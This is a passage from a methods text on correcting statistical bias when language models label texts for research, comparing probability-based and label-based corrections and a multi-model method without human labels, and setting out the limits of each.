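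In a later study with newer models, *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) found that correction helped, but how much depended on the method. They used GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B on three collections of texts and asked each model for the probability of every category. They then compared two versions of the correction, one that kept the probabilities and one that kept only the most likely category. If a model gives "at fault" a probability of 0.55 in one dispute and 0.95 in another, the second version treats the two disputes alike.

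The table shows the typical error of the regression coefficients, in percentage points, for two of the collections. Each range covers the three models. The learned correction follows the approach of Egami and colleagues.

| Method | Hate speech (300 comments judged by people) | Protest reports (450 human labels) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Simple correction, categories | 5.7–6.3 | 5.2–5.4 |
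| Simple correction, probabilities | 4.8–5.8 | 4.4–4.5 |
| Learned correction, probabilities | 4.7–4.8 | 4.1–4.3 |
| No correction, categories | 3.3–5.5 | 3.4–4.0 |

When the model gave categories, the simple correction did no better than the human labels alone. Asking for probabilities instead reduced the error in all nine comparisons of model and collection, with both the simple and the learned correction. The learned correction with probabilities also did better than the human labels alone every time. Asking for probabilities requires almost nothing extra, so a researcher who plans to correct the results has good reason to ask for them.

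The protest reports in the last row are the best argument for using uncorrected verdicts. All three models' raw labels came closer to the full human result than any corrected estimate did, because correction with only 450 human labels replaced a small bias with a larger chance error. But the bias was very large for some of the offensiveness ratings, and researchers need human labels to find out how large it is in their own data.

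### Several models and no people

Human verdicts are expensive, so it would be useful to correct models by comparing them with one another. In August 2026, Egami and Shin proposed a way to do this in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*. Their method needs at least three imperfect judges but no human standard.

The method assumes that among texts with the same true label and known features, one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under that assumption, judges agree more often than chance only because their verdicts reflect the same truth. A researcher can then use the pattern of agreement among three judges to work out each one's error rates, provided that at least one of them is known to blame guilty people more often than innocent ones. These rates let the researcher correct the downstream estimate.

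In a simulation where the assumption held, the method's 95% intervals contained the true value 94.8% of the time with three judges, compared with 1.8% for a simple majority vote. Egami and Shin then tried the method on 1,412 real online complaints about Chinese officials, using labels from GPT-4, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4. They wanted to estimate how much more or less likely a complaint was to be reported upward if it accused prefecture officials of wrongdoing.

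| Method | Estimated coefficient (full human labels: −1.04) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| One model, uncorrected | −1.87 to −0.39 | 15–57% |
| Three models, no human labels | −0.84 | 86% |
| Design-based supervised learning, 500 human labels | −1.28 | 98% |

The new method was much better than relying on any single model. Its estimate was slightly closer to the human result than the estimate that used 500 human labels, but its intervals missed that result more often across repeated samples.

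The assumption looks doubtful for moral verdicts. Suppose people blame 40% of narrators, half of them for serious faults and half for small ones, such as leaving dishes in the sink. Suppose also that every model ignores small faults, but that its other mistakes are independent of the other models'. The models' verdicts would then be the same as if people blamed only the 20% of narrators with serious faults. The method would report 20%, half the true rate, and its interval would not reveal the error.

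Egami and Shin allow for some shared errors by adjusting for features of the text, such as its length or difficulty. This helps when those features explain why the models err on the same texts, but not if the models are all equally unable to detect small faults, because their verdicts then contain no information about which of those faults people would blame someone for.

Egami and Shin also suggest checking whether different sets of three models give the same estimate. In the example, every set would give 20%, so the check would detect nothing. They warn that passing the check doesn't establish independence.

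Models may share mistakes, since those in the study of election posts agreed with one another about speculation far more than they agreed with people. Egami and Shin recommend choosing models from different families. They also suggest adding human annotators as one of the imperfect judges, since people may make different mistakes from the models. When it is seriously in doubt whether the judges' mistakes are independent, they advise collecting at least a small sample of human labels. Researchers can use these labels to test for independence and to correct the estimate without assuming it.

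### What the human sample can't supply

Correction recovers the human benchmark's verdict, which may be wrong. If the people in the sample are harsher on men than on women, or misread the posts, even a perfectly corrected estimate will reflect that.

The researcher also has to decide what to count as the human verdict when people disagree. If one randomly chosen person judges each sampled dispute, the correction estimates the average share of people who blame the narrator. If several people judge each dispute and the researcher records the majority verdict, the correction estimates the share of disputes in which most people blame the narrator. If 60% of people blame the narrator in every dispute, the first method gives about 60%, while the second gives close to 100% when enough people judge each dispute.

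*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* advises against using model labels at all where the concept is contested and expert disagreement is meaningful in itself. That seems too strict when the goal is an average, because the corrected estimate reflects the disagreement in the human sample. The advice is reasonable for anyone who needs a verdict on each case, because the correction changes the total but doesn't identify which of the 10,000 narrators the model wrongly cleared.

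A correction also doesn't carry over to a new population. The conservative judge's figure needed 18.8 points added where people blamed 40% of narrators. In a collection where they blame 20%, the same judge would report 11.6%, and adding the old correction would give 30.4%. The gap between the judge's figure and the human one shrinks, even though the judge's error rates haven't changed, because there are fewer blamed narrators to miss. If the disputes also differ in kind, the error rates may change as well. Design-based supervised learning therefore excludes cases where researchers can't sample from the collection they want to study.

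A new model needs a new correction too. The strict judge that catches 95% of faults and clears 60% of innocent people would find 62% of people at fault in the original collection, and adding the old correction of 18.8 points would give 80.8%. If the disputes are the same, the researcher can measure the new gap by running the new model on those that people have already judged. But if those human verdicts have since been published, the new model may have been trained on them, and the researcher would need new ones.
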